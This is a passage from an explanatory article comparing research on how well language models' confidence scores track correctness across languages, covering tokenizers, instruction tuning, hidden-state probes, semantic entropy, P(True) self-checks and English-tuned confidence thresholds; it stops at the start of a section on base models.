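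## The case that training data and tuning matter more than the tokenizer

Multiple-choice tests provide the best argument that training data and tuning matter more than the tokenizer. The model reads a question with four options and answers A, B, C or D. Each letter is the same single token whether the question is in English or Hindi, so the confidence score is the probability of one token, not a sum or average over several. If that probability is still less reliable in Hindi, the splitting of the answer into tokens can't be the reason.

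The argument refutes the arithmetic in the two worked examples, but the tokenizer could still affect accuracy through how it splits the question. Ghosh and Jyothi found that unusual splits of a prompt lower accuracy.

### How large the gap is

Before chatbots became common, researchers had noticed that language models' confidence was unreliable outside English. In *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022) found that two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, were poorly calibrated, especially in languages with little training text, such as Swahili. Swahili was the least-resourced language the researchers could test, although the models covered about 100 languages.

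*Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to more than 100 languages and eight families of open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. It used human translations of two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMMLU (exam questions in 15 languages) and Belebele (reading questions in 122 language varieties). Every prompt included eight solved examples in the question's language. The table shows the MMMLU results, where "other" is the average of the 14 non-English languages.

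| Model | ECE, English | ECE, other | AUROC, English | AUROC, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 4.6% | 23.1% | 80.4% | 64.1% |
| DeepSeek | 9.1% | 26.2% | 66.2% | 57.1% |
| Mistral | 23.9% | 34.2% | 73.8% | 63.7% |
| Phi | 20.5% | 27.1% | 71.1% | 57.4% |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% | 74.7% | 68.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% | 78.2% | 70.2% |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% | 82.3% | 73.4% |
| Olmo3 | 28.7% | 27.2% | 64.7% | 56.4% |

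All eight models ranked their answers better in English, and all but Olmo3 were also better calibrated. The ranking gap is the more solid result because it exceeds the margin of error in seven models, compared with five for the calibration gap. Calibration didn't improve with size in Llama 3.1. The 70-billion-parameter version had an average ECE of 23.5% over the 15 languages, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter version.

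The most informative comparison is between two generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, which use practically the same tokenizer. Qwen2.5's training text covered 29 languages, while Qwen3's covered 119 and was twice as large. The gap in ECE fell from 5.5 points to 1.6, which is too small to distinguish from zero, and the tokenizer can hardly explain the change. But the gap in AUROC didn't shrink (8.1 points in Qwen2.5, 8.9 in Qwen3), because ranking improved in English about as much as in other languages. Alibaba also changed how it tuned the models, so the extra languages may not fully explain the better calibration.

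Zhou and colleagues also repeated the test on Llama 3 using the probability of each option's full text instead of its label. This reintroduces the splitting of answers into tokens, so if splitting were the main problem, the gap should have grown. It shrank, from 18.5 to 6.9 points in ECE and from 16.3 to 5.6 points in AUROC. But this is weak evidence, because the check used only 200 questions per language and the gap shrank mostly through Llama 3 doing much worse in English, where its accuracy fell from 61% to 40%.

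### Too little confidence or too much

Zhou and colleagues found two patterns of miscalibration and linked them to the models' training. Llama 3, which Meta tuned mainly on English, was well calibrated in English but underconfident in most other languages. Outside English, its accuracy averaged 41% and its confidence 35%. About 79% of its correct answers in those languages had confidence below 50%, compared with 26% in English. Aya, which Cohere built to work in many languages, was overconfident in all of them, including English. Its confidence averaged 77% and its accuracy 49%.

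A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would therefore reject most of Llama 3's correct non-English answers and accept many of Aya's wrong ones. Tuning is a plausible cause of this difference, but the two models also differ in tokenizer and training text, so this comparison can't establish that tuning is responsible.

Llama 3's calibration figures also warrant some caution. In Chinese, its accuracy was 23.1% and its mean confidence 23.2%, and Zhou and colleagues say that the individual confidences clustered around that level. ECE should then be close to zero, but the published figure is 41.9%. The published mean confidences for right and wrong answers would allow 36% at most. A mean confidence below 25% is also odd, because the largest of four probabilities that add up to one must be at least 25%. Perhaps the model gave some of its probability to tokens other than the four labels. If so, part of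 its underconfidence comes from how it formats answers in each language, not from doubt about which answer is right. The gap in AUROC is the safer finding because it doesn't depend on the calculation behind the strange ECE.

The pattern also reverses when Llama 3 writes out its answers. Zhou and colleagues gave it grade-school maths problems in eight languages and used the length-normalised probability of the solution as its confidence. The last column of the table is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which equals the model's mean confidence if it was overconfident throughout.

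| Language | Accuracy | ECE | Implied mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 65.6% | 18.9% | 84.5% |
| Spanish | 56.4% | 27.8% | 84.2% |
| German | 51.6% | 32.5% | 84.1% |
| Russian | 47.2% | 37.9% | 85.1% |
| French | 44.8% | 40.1% | 84.9% |
| Japanese | 44.0% | 40.0% | 84.0% |
| Thai | 36.4% | 48.4% | 84.8% |
| Bengali | 14.0% | 73.3% | 87.3% |

Llama 3 was about 85% confident in every language, while its accuracy ranged from 14% to 66%. On short factual questions in seven languages, the same calculation gives a confidence of 64% to 69%, while accuracy ranged from 18% to 52%. So Llama 3 is underconfident outside English only in its label probabilities. When it writes longer text, it is overconfident, especially in languages where its accuracy is lower.

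Fragmentation doesn't visibly inflate these scores, since the figure for Bengali is only about three points above the one for English. This is consistent with the model failing to lower its confidence in languages where it does badly. But the two averages could also be close because the model is less sure of its Bengali and the extra, easily predicted tokens bring the average back up. Telling these explanations apart would require the probabilities of individual tokens, or a test of the same model with another tokenizer.

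### When a low calibration error means little

On MMMLU, Llama 3's lowest ECE outside English was 8.2%, in Yoruba, compared with 13.9% in French. The model answered only 27.4% of the Yoruba questions correctly, barely more than the 25% it would get by guessing. The ECE was low because the model's mean confidence, 29.4%, was close to its accuracy.

The confidence score still barely separated right answers from wrong ones. Right answers in Yoruba had a mean confidence of 31.5% and wrong ones 28.7%, compared with 68.0% and 44.2% in English. The AUROC was 58%. Rejecting answers with confidence below 50% would discard 94% of the right answers in Yoruba, and lowering the threshold would let in wrong answers almost as fast as right ones. Zhou and colleagues warn against interpreting calibration figures where accuracy is no better than chance.

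To test whether calibration follows the amount of training text, Zhou and colleagues used each language's share of the pages in Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, as a proxy, because Meta hasn't released Llama 3's training data. On Belebele, languages with a larger share tended to have better Brier scores (a rank correlation of −0.59, where lower scores are better) and better AUROC (0.66).

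On the same test, however, ECE was lower in Lao (2.1%) and Oromo (2.4%) than in English (4.0%) or German (13.4%). As with Yoruba, the low ECE came with low accuracy, about 32% in both languages. The Brier score is also flawed here because it partly measures accuracy. A model that gives every answer the same, perfectly calibrated confidence gets a Brier score of 0.22 if it is right 32% of the time and 0.11 if it is right 87% of the time, though in neither case does its confidence help separate right answers from wrong ones. The correlation with AUROC is therefore the best evidence that confidence is more useful in languages with more text on the web.

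A few of the Belebele results suggest a problem besides missing knowledge. Llama 3 scored between 0.2% and 4% in Armenian, Burmese, Georgian and Khmer, where guessing would have scored 25%. It probably answered with something other than one of the four labels. The tokenizer may have contributed by making the prompts very long, since it splits Khmer into many small tokens and every prompt contained eight solved examples.

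### What instruction tuning changes

In instruction tuning, developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it further on examples of requests and good responses. They normally keep the same tokenizer, so testing a model on the same questions before and after tuning shows the effect of tuning alone.

Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning*, using three base models and three sets of instructions in high-resource languages. They tested the models on GlobalMMLU, which has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in each of 42 languages. Average ECE rose in all nine combinations, while accuracy rose little or not at all in most of them. The table shows two of the models before and after tuning on the OpenHermes dataset.

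| Language | Gemma 2 (2B): accuracy | Gemma 2 (2B): ECE | Llama 3.1 (8B): accuracy | Llama 3.1 (8B): ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 46.1% → 52.9% | 3.2% → 31.1% | 60.3% → 62.7% | 2.0% → 7.4% |
| Hindi | 31.2% → 36.3% | 5.5% → 41.7% | 43.3% → 42.7% | 1.9% → 6.8% |
| Igbo | 28.9% → 30.6% | 6.8% → 29.5% | 35.6% → 34.9% | 3.3% → 5.1% |
| Hausa | 28.8% → 30.7% | 5.0% → 23.9% | 34.7% → 33.8% | 3.7% → 4.6% |
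| Amharic | 26.8% → 28.1% | 7.1% → 18.7% | 29.2% → 29.7% | 5.5% → 6.4% |

Tuning made the models more confident even in languages that the instructions didn't include. In Yoruba, for example, confidence rose but accuracy didn't change. The effect on calibration depended heavily on the instructions used. Gemma's average ECE over the 42 languages rose from 5.1% to 18.5% after tuning on one dataset and to 31.7% after tuning on another. The training objective also mattered. When Huang and colleagues used label smoothing, which trains a model towards slightly less than full certainty, ECE fell from 31.7% to 4.4% with the same instructions and tokenizer.

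The untuned Llama model may provide even stronger evidence. Its ECE was 1.9% in Hindi and 2.0% in English, so Llama 3's tokenizer doesn't prevent good calibration in Hindi. When Zhou and colleagues tested the same base model with Meta's tuning, its ECE in Hindi was 28.3%. The two groups computed confidence differently, and the caution about Llama 3's ECE applies here too, so we can't attribute the whole difference to tuning.

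These results show that tuning can change what a confidence score means by far more than most safeguards could tolerate. They are less clear about the gap between languages. Tuning raised Llama's ECE by 5.4 points in English but by less than one point in Amharic, and Gemma's rose more in English than in Igbo, Hausa or Amharic. Tuning also doesn't always harm calibration. On a harder test with up to ten options per question, tuning on two of the three datasets slightly improved the calibration of the third model, Mistral.

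### Changing only the tokenizer

The opposite experiment keeps the training fixed and swaps the tokenizer. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models of about one billion parameters with the same architecture, mix of training text and starting values, each with a different existing tokenizer. They wrote easy questions, such as what the capital of France is, and had native speakers translate them into Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish. The speakers then altered the questions as real users might, with typing errors, missing accents or letters from the wrong keyboard.

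With the alterations, the models lost between 17% and 27% of their accuracy, depending on the tokenizer. Noise such as typing and spacing errors caused an average loss of 21% in languages other than English, compared with 15% in English. This is likely because an error breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar pieces. For instance, one spacing error in a Turkish phrase made Llama's tokenizer split both words in the wrong places.

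Splitting text into more tokens didn't generally make the models more fragile. The most robust model used TokenMonster, a tokenizer with a small vocabulary of 32,000 tokens built only from English text. A model that read single bytes, and so needed the most tokens, lost less accuracy than average. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that TokenMonster did well because it splits a given word more consistently. Robustness hardly changed between 300 million and one billion parameters and improved only slightly at seven billion, so they concluded that the tokenizer's design matters more than model size.

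That conclusion doesn't extend to the amount of training text in a language. Every language in *TokSuite* had at least 15 billion tokens, so none was scarce. The models were also trained on the same number of tokens rather than the same amount of text, so the byte-level model was trained on about 100 gigabytes of text and the one with Gemma 2's tokenizer on 471. Altıntaş and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with equal amounts of text and found that the unequal amounts didn't explain the differences in robustness.

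*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* compares models trained with 54 tokenizers on the same mix of text in 31 languages, including scarce ones such as Tamil, which made up less than 0.1% of the text. Differences between languages accounted for 99.4% of the variance in bits per byte, so the tokenizer accounted for at most 0.6%.

This result is not decisive evidence for the second interpretation. Much of the 99.4% comes from the bias of bits per byte towards certain scripts rather than from how well the model learned each language. Most of the 54 tokenizers were sensible multilingual designs of similar size, which limits how much they could differ. The tokenizer's effect was measurable in every language and tended to be largest in languages with the least training text (a rank correlation of −0.52).

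The two experiments show how much a tokenizer can change accuracy and prediction, but neither measured confidence, so any effect on calibration has to be inferred.

### Why scarce data and poor vocabulary coverage are hard to separate

Someone who blames the tokenizer can reply that a correlation between a language's share of web text and the model's calibration in that language would appear whether the cause was the tokenizer, the training or both. A language that is rare in the model's training text is usually also rare in the text used to build the tokenizer, so it gets few tokens of its own.

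The MMMLU results for Llama 3 illustrate the problem. The table groups the 14 non-English languages in two ways and shows each group's average AUROC, calculated from Zhou and colleagues' published scores for each language. The second column leaves out Chinese, where accuracy was below chance.

| Grouping | All 14 languages | Without Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| High-resource against low-resource | 65.8% against 61.1% | 68.0% against 61.1% |
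| Latin script against other scripts | 67.1% against 59.4% | 67.1% against 61.2% |

Script makes a bigger difference than the amount of training data when Chinese is included, which favours the tokenizer explanation, but a smaller one when Chinese is left out. Comparing individual languages doesn't settle the matter either. Swahili has little training text but uses Latin letters, while Korean has plenty of text and its own script, and their AUROCs are nearly the same (61.1% and 62.6%).

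*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* describes a test that separates the tokenizer's effect from that of the training data. The researchers trained a tokenizer on a sample that reversed the usual language shares, so that Tamil had the largest, but left the model's own training text unchanged. Tamil's bits per byte rose by 0.27, the largest deterioration of any language, although Tamil should have improved the most if poor vocabulary coverage were the main obstacle. The rise was about half as large when the model never saw the same document twice. The researchers suspect that the model had too little Tamil text to learn what the many new Tamil tokens meant.

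Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's sample also made results worse for that language, in all 31 cases. Part of the loss arises because, without suitable tokens, the same text uses more of the model's fixed token budget, so the model reads less text in that language, typically about 18% less. A poor tokenizer can therefore reduce the training data a model gets in a language, and without enough data, even a large vocabulary can be useless.

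## The case that models still register doubt internally in other languages

A poor confidence score in Bengali could mean that the model contains no information about whether its answer is right, or that it contains this information but its output probabilities don't reflect it. According to the third interpretation of the evidence, the model often does contain the information.

A language model is a stack of layers, 32 of them in the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. At each token, every layer updates a list of numbers called the hidden state, and the model converts the last layer's hidden state into token probabilities. To find out what a hidden state contains, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that uses the hidden state to predict something, such as whether the model's answer is correct.

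### Three error detectors in five languages

In *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?*, Datta, Chilukuri and colleagues (2026) tested four Mistral and Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They asked the models questions in English, German, Hindi, Bengali and Urdu about the capital, country or official language of various places. They also gave them multiple-choice exam questions in every language except Urdu. They then compared three ways of detecting wrong answers.

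The probe is a small neural network that reads the final layer as the model produces the first token of its answer. It learns from answers already marked right or wrong. Because it reads a single position, the number of tokens in the answer doesn't directly affect its score.

SelfCheckGPT needs no training. The model generates one main answer, then 20 more with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The method measures how well the wording of the main answer matches the other 20, on the assumption that answers vary more when their content is made up than when the model has learned it.

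Semantic entropy also uses repeated answers but compares their meanings, so that "Paris" and "It is Paris" count as agreement. *HalluScan* (2026) describes a simple version. If $K$ answers fall into $M$ groups with the same meaning, and group $k$ contains $|C_k|$ of them, then

$$H_{\text{sem}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{M} p_k \ln p_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{|C_k|}{K}.$$

Suppose a model names the same town in seven out of ten answers, a second town in two and a third in one. The semantic entropy is 0.80 nats, on a scale from zero if all ten answers agreed to 2.30 if they all differed. Each answer counts once however many tokens it takes, so this count-based version avoids the length problem of sequence probability. Datta and colleagues weighted each answer by its average token probability, which brings back some dependence on the tokenizer.

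The table shows their results for capitals and for humanities exam questions, averaged over the four models. The detector columns give the AUROC.

| Language | Capitals: accuracy | Probe | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy | Humanities: accuracy | Probe | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | 79% | 74% | 71% | 66% | 79% | 58% | 61% |
| German | 64% | 75% | 70% | 64% | 56% | 75% | 60% | 62% |
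| Hindi | 32% | 71% | 65% | 59% | 46% | 66% | 54% | 57% |
| Bengali | 28% | 74% | 66% | 61% | 42% | 62% | 53% | 56% |
| Urdu | 26% | 70% | 67% | 59% | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

On questions about capitals, accuracy in Bengali is little more than a third of the English figure, but the probe loses only five points. The contrast is greater on questions about official languages, where accuracy falls from 81% in English to 38% in Urdu while the probe's AUROC rises from 83% to 86%. Datta and colleagues conclude that the detectors' performance drops much less than the models' own.

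That conclusion partly reflects the different scales of the two measures. Accuracy on capitals can fall almost to zero, but a useless detector still has an AUROC of 50%. It is fairer to compare how much of the advantage over guessing survives. On capitals in Bengali, the models lost 64% of their English accuracy and the probe lost 17% of its advantage, so the conclusion holds there. On the humanities questions, where guessing gets 25%, the models and the probe both lost 59% of their advantage. The smallest model, Mistral-7B, was close to guessing on the Bengali exam questions, as was its probe, with an AUROC of 51% to 52%.

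Part of the accuracy gap may also come from grading. The researchers counted an answer as right if it contained the reference answer word for word. In a manual check of answers about capitals, this rule matched a person's grading 90% of the time in English and 80% to 82% in the other languages, mostly because it rejected correct names spelled differently.

A trained probe might also succeed without detecting doubt. It was trained on about 2,000 questions of the same form, such as "What is the capital of X?", and could have learned which kinds of places the model tends to get wrong. Semantic entropy can't learn such patterns, and on questions about capitals it lost about half of its advantage over guessing in Bengali and more than half in Urdu. On questions about official languages, however, it stayed between 66% and 69% in all five languages.

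The study didn't test output token probabilities as a detector, so it doesn't establish that hidden states are better. It did measure entropy at the first token of the answer, which averaged 0.36 for capitals in English and 1.47 in Bengali. The output probabilities therefore also reflected some of the extra uncertainty.

### Reading confidence from earlier layers

Zhou and colleagues, whose benchmark results appeared in the previous section, compared the final layer with earlier ones directly. Normally, only the final hidden state passes through the output matrix $W$, which turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. They applied the same matrix to the hidden state $h_\ell$ of every layer $\ell$:

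$$p_\ell = \text{softmax}(W h_\ell), \qquad \text{confidence}_\ell = p_\ell(\hat{y}),$$

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities and $\hat{y}$ is the answer the model finally gives. The answer, and so the accuracy, is the same at every layer. Only the confidence changes, which allows a separate ECE for each layer.

In English, calibration improved with depth and was best at the final layer, but in nearly all other languages it was best a few layers earlier, from about layer 24 of 32 in Llama 3, and then got worse. The pattern appeared in all eight model families and in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent meaning in a form largely shared between languages, and that training dominated by English distorts the processing in the final layers. The evidence fits this explanation, but they didn't retrain a model to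 test it.

As with Llama 3's low ECE in Yoruba, a lower ECE in an earlier layer isn't necessarily a better signal. Confidence in the final answer tends to start low and rise through the layers. If a model ends up overconfident, its average confidence probably matches its accuracy at some earlier layer, which can make ECE low there. This may have happened in the most dramatic result, where one confidence score on Bengali maths problems had an ECE of 66.0% at the final layer and 1.6% at layer 23. Llama 3 got only 18% of those problems right.

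AUROC helps distinguish a better signal from a lucky match. The table shows AUROC and ECE for several ways of using the layers, on multiple-choice questions that Zhou and colleagues hadn't used to choose them.

| Source of confidence | Llama 3: ECE | Llama 3: AUROC | Aya: ECE | Aya: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 22.4% | 64.1% | 24.4% | 68.3% |
| Best single layer for all languages | 14.3% | 71.4% | 17.6% | 66.7% |
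| Average of good layers for all languages | 11.8% | 73.9% | 13.1% | 68.6% |
| Average of good layers for each language (LACE) | 6.0% | 72.9% | 11.4% | 68.4% |
| LACE with isotonic regression | 3.1% | 69.1% | 3.5% | 67.1% |

LACE (Language-Aware Confidence Ensemble) uses labelled questions in each language to find the layers with a lower ECE than the final layer, then averages those layers' probabilities. The last row adds isotonic regression, which uses the same questions to map each score to the accuracy observed at that score.

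Llama 3's earlier layers clearly contain a better signal, since they improve ranking as well as calibration. The ranking gain was larger in the 70-billion-parameter model, where LACE raised AUROC from 65.2% to 79.4%. For Aya, ranking hardly changed on these questions and got slightly worse on a reading test, so LACE mostly corrects the scale of Aya's scores. Simpler methods can also do that. Isotonic regression on Aya's final layer cut ECE from 24.4% to 9.2% with a single mapping for all languages. It might have done better with a separate mapping for each language, which LACE has.

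The benefit is smaller when models write their own answers. LACE halved Llama 3's average ECE outside English on maths problems, from 38.4% to 19.3%, but reduced it only from 25.7% to 21.1% on short factual questions. ECE for English rose by about three points in both tests, although a system could keep using the final layer for English.

### Whether a detector trained on one language works in another

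To train and test a probe in the same language, Datta and colleagues needed labelled answers in that language. They found that a probe trained on English doesn't work in every language, although it should if doubt looks the same inside a model whatever the language. On questions about official languages, the AUROC for Urdu fell from 86% with a probe trained on Urdu to 52% with one trained on English. Training on all five languages together recovered most of the loss.

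The paper illustrates the problem with an invented example in which a hidden state is a single number. In English, wrong answers are around −5 and right ones around 5, while in Urdu, wrong answers are around 10 and right ones around −10. Each language separates the two perfectly, but a rule learned in English would misclassify every Urdu answer. In the real tests, the English probe usually scored close to chance in Urdu, so what it had learned was mostly irrelevant there rather than reversed.

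In *Shared Doubt*, Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026) reached a more optimistic conclusion. They trained a linear probe on a weighted average of all layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, and tested it on languages it wasn't trained on. Their main experiments used a probe trained on French, but they also trained one on English, which allows a direct comparison. The table shows how many points of AUROC a probe loses when it is trained on English instead of the tested language. The figures for Datta and colleagues are averages over four models and use the version of their probe that reads attention, the part of a layer that combines information from other tokens.

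| Study | Questions | Tested languages | Loss of AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datta and colleagues | Capitals, countries, official languages | German, Hindi, Bengali, Urdu | 12 to 34 points |
| Datta and colleagues | Multiple-choice exam questions | German, Hindi, Bengali | 2 to 7 points |
| Kyriakou and colleagues | Varied factual questions | French, Spanish, Polish, Russian, Japanese | 4 to 16 points |
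| Kyriakou and colleagues | Exam questions without the options | French, Spanish, Polish, Russian, Japanese | from a gain of 2 to a loss of 6 points |

The studies' results therefore agree on exam questions but differ on factual recall. The choice of languages can't fully explain this difference. German is close to English, yet the English probe lost 12 to 26 points on the recall questions in German, more than Kyriakou and colleagues found in Russian.

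A likelier explanation is that different layers represent different things. Just before the answer begins, the final layer mostly represents the token the model is about to write. In a multiple-choice test, that token is usually A, B, C or D in every language, so a probe trained on English can recognise the same states in Hindi. In an open-ended question about official languages, it may be the start of "German" in English and of "Deutsch" in German. The middle layers depend less on the wording. When Kyriakou and colleagues removed middle layers from their probe, its performance dropped, while removing late layers sometimes improved transfer to new languages.

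The type of question is another possible reason. A probe trained only on questions about capitals can learn shortcuts that depend on English place names, and varied questions make this harder. Separating the two explanations would require running both probes on the same questions.

Transfer also depends on the model. *CrossHallu* (2026) tested it between English and Arabic in six models and found it feasible in some, such as Phi4-mini and Ministral, where the internal features of the two languages overlapped substantially. Hidden states transferred better than attention features. But attention alone doesn't explain the failures that Datta and colleagues found, because their other probe, which didn't use attention, had similar losses.

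A probe trained in one language may still rank answers usefully in another but be poorly calibrated there. On factual questions in Japanese, the English-trained probe for Llama had an AUROC of 64% and an ECE of 68%. Llama got only 14% of these questions right, so if the probe was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 82%. A gate with a threshold of 0.5 would probably have accepted most of the wrong answers. Kyriakou and colleagues found that ranking got worse as languages became less similar, while calibration depended more on whether the model was about equally accurate in both languages.

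### Whether hidden states beat output probabilities

The third interpretation also depends on output probabilities doing worse than hidden states, but *Shared Doubt* reports results that do not fit this well. On factual questions, the length-normalised probability of Qwen3's answers had an AUROC of 81% in Spanish, 79% in Russian and 81% in Japanese, while the French-trained hidden-state probe scored 82%, 80% and 64%. The output probabilities therefore ranked answers almost as well as the probe in Spanish and Russian, and better in Japanese.

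The probe was much better calibrated, with an ECE of 16% to 20% on these questions against 56% to 62% for the output probabilities. But the probe was trained on answers marked right or wrong, most of them wrong, so it tended to give low scores. The output probabilities were not adjusted in this way. A baseline based only on the accuracy in the training data, and not on the answer itself, had an average ECE of 4%, so good calibration here requires little information about the model's doubt.

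In Japanese, a probe trained on Japanese reached an AUROC of about 87%, higher than the output probabilities on the same questions. The hidden states can therefore contain more information than the output probabilities, but extracting it may require labelled answers in the language being tested.

### Amharic and the problem of supplied answers

Most of these languages have plenty of text online, but *MULTIHALUDET* (Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi, 2026) included Amharic, which has much less. Its detector summarises the hidden states from 32 layers and passes them, with some statistics about the next token, through a series of classifiers. With Mistral-7B, its AUROC on one set of questions and answers was 98.4% in English, 96.2% in French, 89.1% in Bengali and 78.5% in Amharic. The best competing method scored 62.3% in Amharic. The decline across languages was similar with Llama 2.

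These figures measure how well a detector recognised false statements in text from another source, not a model's doubt about its own answers. Alvi and colleagues gave the models ready-made answers, some right and some wrong, which Gemini 2.5 Flash had translated from English. In the second dataset, TriviaQA, the right answers came from the original quiz and the wrong ones from a small language model, so the detector could have identified some of them by differences in style. That might help explain scores above 98% in English.

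The questions and answers had the same content in every language, so the drop in Amharic suggests that the internal signal weakens when the model knows the language less well, as it did on the Bengali exam questions. Translation errors could also contribute. The AUROC of 78.5% doesn't show that doubt transfers from English, because Alvi and colleagues don't separate detectors trained only on English from those also trained on Amharic.

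### Asking the model to check its own answer

A developer can also ask the model whether its answer is true and use the probability of the token "True" as the confidence score. This method, known as P(True), needs no probe. Like the multiple-choice scores, it uses the probability of only one token.

Asking a model whether its own answer is true involves up to three languages: those of the question, the answer and the request to check it. Most experiments change all three at once. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) varied them separately in ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using English, French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean and Hindi. Each model answered every question in 36 combinations of question and answer language, then checked each answer in all six languages. The words "True"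 and "False" stayed in English throughout, so the scored tokens didn't change.

The average AUROC was 69% on multiple-choice questions and about 80% to 82% on two sets of open questions. Calibration was poor, with an average ECE between 27% and 37%. On the open questions, AUROC rose by about two to three points when the answer was in the same language as the question or the check, but calibration didn't improve.

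Checking the same answers in a different language shifted average ECE by up to four points. Confidence in individual answers sometimes changed much more. One correct French answer received a confidence of 1.00 when the request to check it was in English or French, but less than 0.001 when the request was in Chinese or Hindi. A developer who checks all answers in English may therefore get different scores from one who checks the same answers in each user's language.

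The exact formula also seems to matter. Yeom and colleagues compared the scores of "True" and "False" and got an average AUROC of at least 69% on every benchmark. Kyriakou and colleagues used the probability of "true" and got between 30% and 60% for Qwen3 8B in Spanish, Russian and Japanese. The questions and prompts differed too, so the formula may not be the only reason for the gap.

Grading was another source of error. An automated judge marked many wrong multiple-choice answers as correct, which would have shrunk the accuracy gap between English and Hindi questions from 19.8 points to 3.8. Human reviewers found the problem, so Yeom and colleagues matched the chosen option to the answer key instead. The reviewers also found that only 61% of the sampled answers were in the requested language.

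### Who can use these methods, and in which languages

Probes and layer methods need access to hidden states, which, as Alvi and colleagues point out, rules out closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude. The companies that run these models can read the hidden states, so the restriction mainly affects outside developers who build on them. P(True) needs only the probabilities of a few tokens, so it can be used when the provider reveals them. Semantic entropy usually needs the probability of each sampled answer, as *OpenHalDet* (2026) specifies, but the counting version needs only the text. The drawback is that the model has to answer the same question many times.

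The evidence is thinnest for languages with the least text. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) sorts 30 languages by the size of their web text collections. The twelve in its two lowest groups include Igbo, Yoruba, Zulu, Oromo and Wolof. None of the twelve appears in the experiments by Datta, Kyriakou, Alvi or Yeom and their colleagues. Zhou and colleagues included Yoruba, but Llama 3 answered the Yoruba questions barely better than chance.

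Results from Spanish or Hindi may not carry over to low-resource languages. Sakajo, Sakai and colleagues (2026), in *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective*, found that the internal representations of low-resource languages differ more in structure from those of English than other languages' representations do. A probe trained on English would then be least likely to work in low-resource languages, where labelled answers for training a new probe are also hardest to find.

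## Does one confidence threshold protect every language equally?

A developer with no labelled answers in Tamil can't train a Tamil probe or check a Tamil threshold. The simplest option is to choose a threshold on English questions and apply it to everyone, which can harm speakers of other languages in two ways, sometimes at once. If accuracy is lower than in English but confidence isn't, the gate accepts more wrong answers. If confidence is lower even for correct answers, the gate holds back more of them, and the user waits for a person or gets nothing.

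Three studies from late 2026 measured these effects. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues) found mainly extra wrong answers. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues) found mainly right answers held back. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues) studied systems that use confidence to decide which questions to send to a larger model.

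Du, Yao and their colleagues tested decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of options. Because the application receives one number per option, it doesn't have to choose between summing and averaging over tokens. The best-known decision model, TypeSafe AI's Jev, never generates text, as *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev* (2026) explains. It picks an option, gives a score on a scale, or estimates the probability that a statement is true. In *TypedBench*, Sharma, Duncan and colleagues (2026) point out that software that acts on wrong probabilities may do something unintended and leave its operators no written reasoning to inspect.

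### When confidence falls less than accuracy

Du and colleagues tested 25 of the 27 highest-ranked open models on the Decision Index, a leaderboard whose public tests are all in English. The models have 26 to 57 billion parameters. The tasks included answering exam questions, solving logic puzzles, choosing a software tool and recognising harmful requests. To compare languages fairly, the researchers used 1,880 English items and 23,746 versions of the same items in 13 other languages.

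For each model, they found the lowest threshold at which 95% of the accepted English answers were right, then applied it unchanged to the other languages. The table shows averages over the 25 models. The first two columns give the change from English in percentage points.

| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
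| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | 91.8% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Chinese | −2.2 | −1.0 | 93.1% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | 93.8% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

Every model was less accurate in every other language than in English, but confidence fell only about half as much as accuracy. In English, average confidence was 0.4 points above accuracy, so most of the overconfidence appears when the language changes. Choosing and testing a threshold on the same items slightly inflates the English result, but the finding held when the researchers chose the threshold on half of the items and tested it on the other half (94.9% in English, 92.5% in the other languages).

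Given 1,000 requests in each language, the gate accepts 850 in English, of which about 43 are wrong. At the same threshold, it accepts 800 in Tamil, of which about 80 are wrong. It lets through nearly twice as many errors in Tamil even though it accepts fewer requests.

The number of right answers the gate holds back changes much less. The published English scores average about 88% over the 19 sets of questions, which would put Tamil at about 80%. On that estimate, the gate holds back about 70 right answers per 1,000 requests in English and about 80 in Tamil.

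Part of the problem in Tamil is that confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones less well than in English, with an AUROC of 85.3% against 89.5% on the same items. A stricter threshold for Tamil could therefore restore 95% accuracy only by accepting far fewer requests.

The averages also hide large differences between tasks. On reasoning tasks, accuracy and confidence both fell by 1.4 points, so confidence followed accuracy as it should. On knowledge questions, accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by 3.3. On tasks about inference and sentiment, accuracy fell by 5.8 points and confidence by only 2.2. (Confidence also lagged in content safety, which a later section covers.)

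### How much depends on the base model

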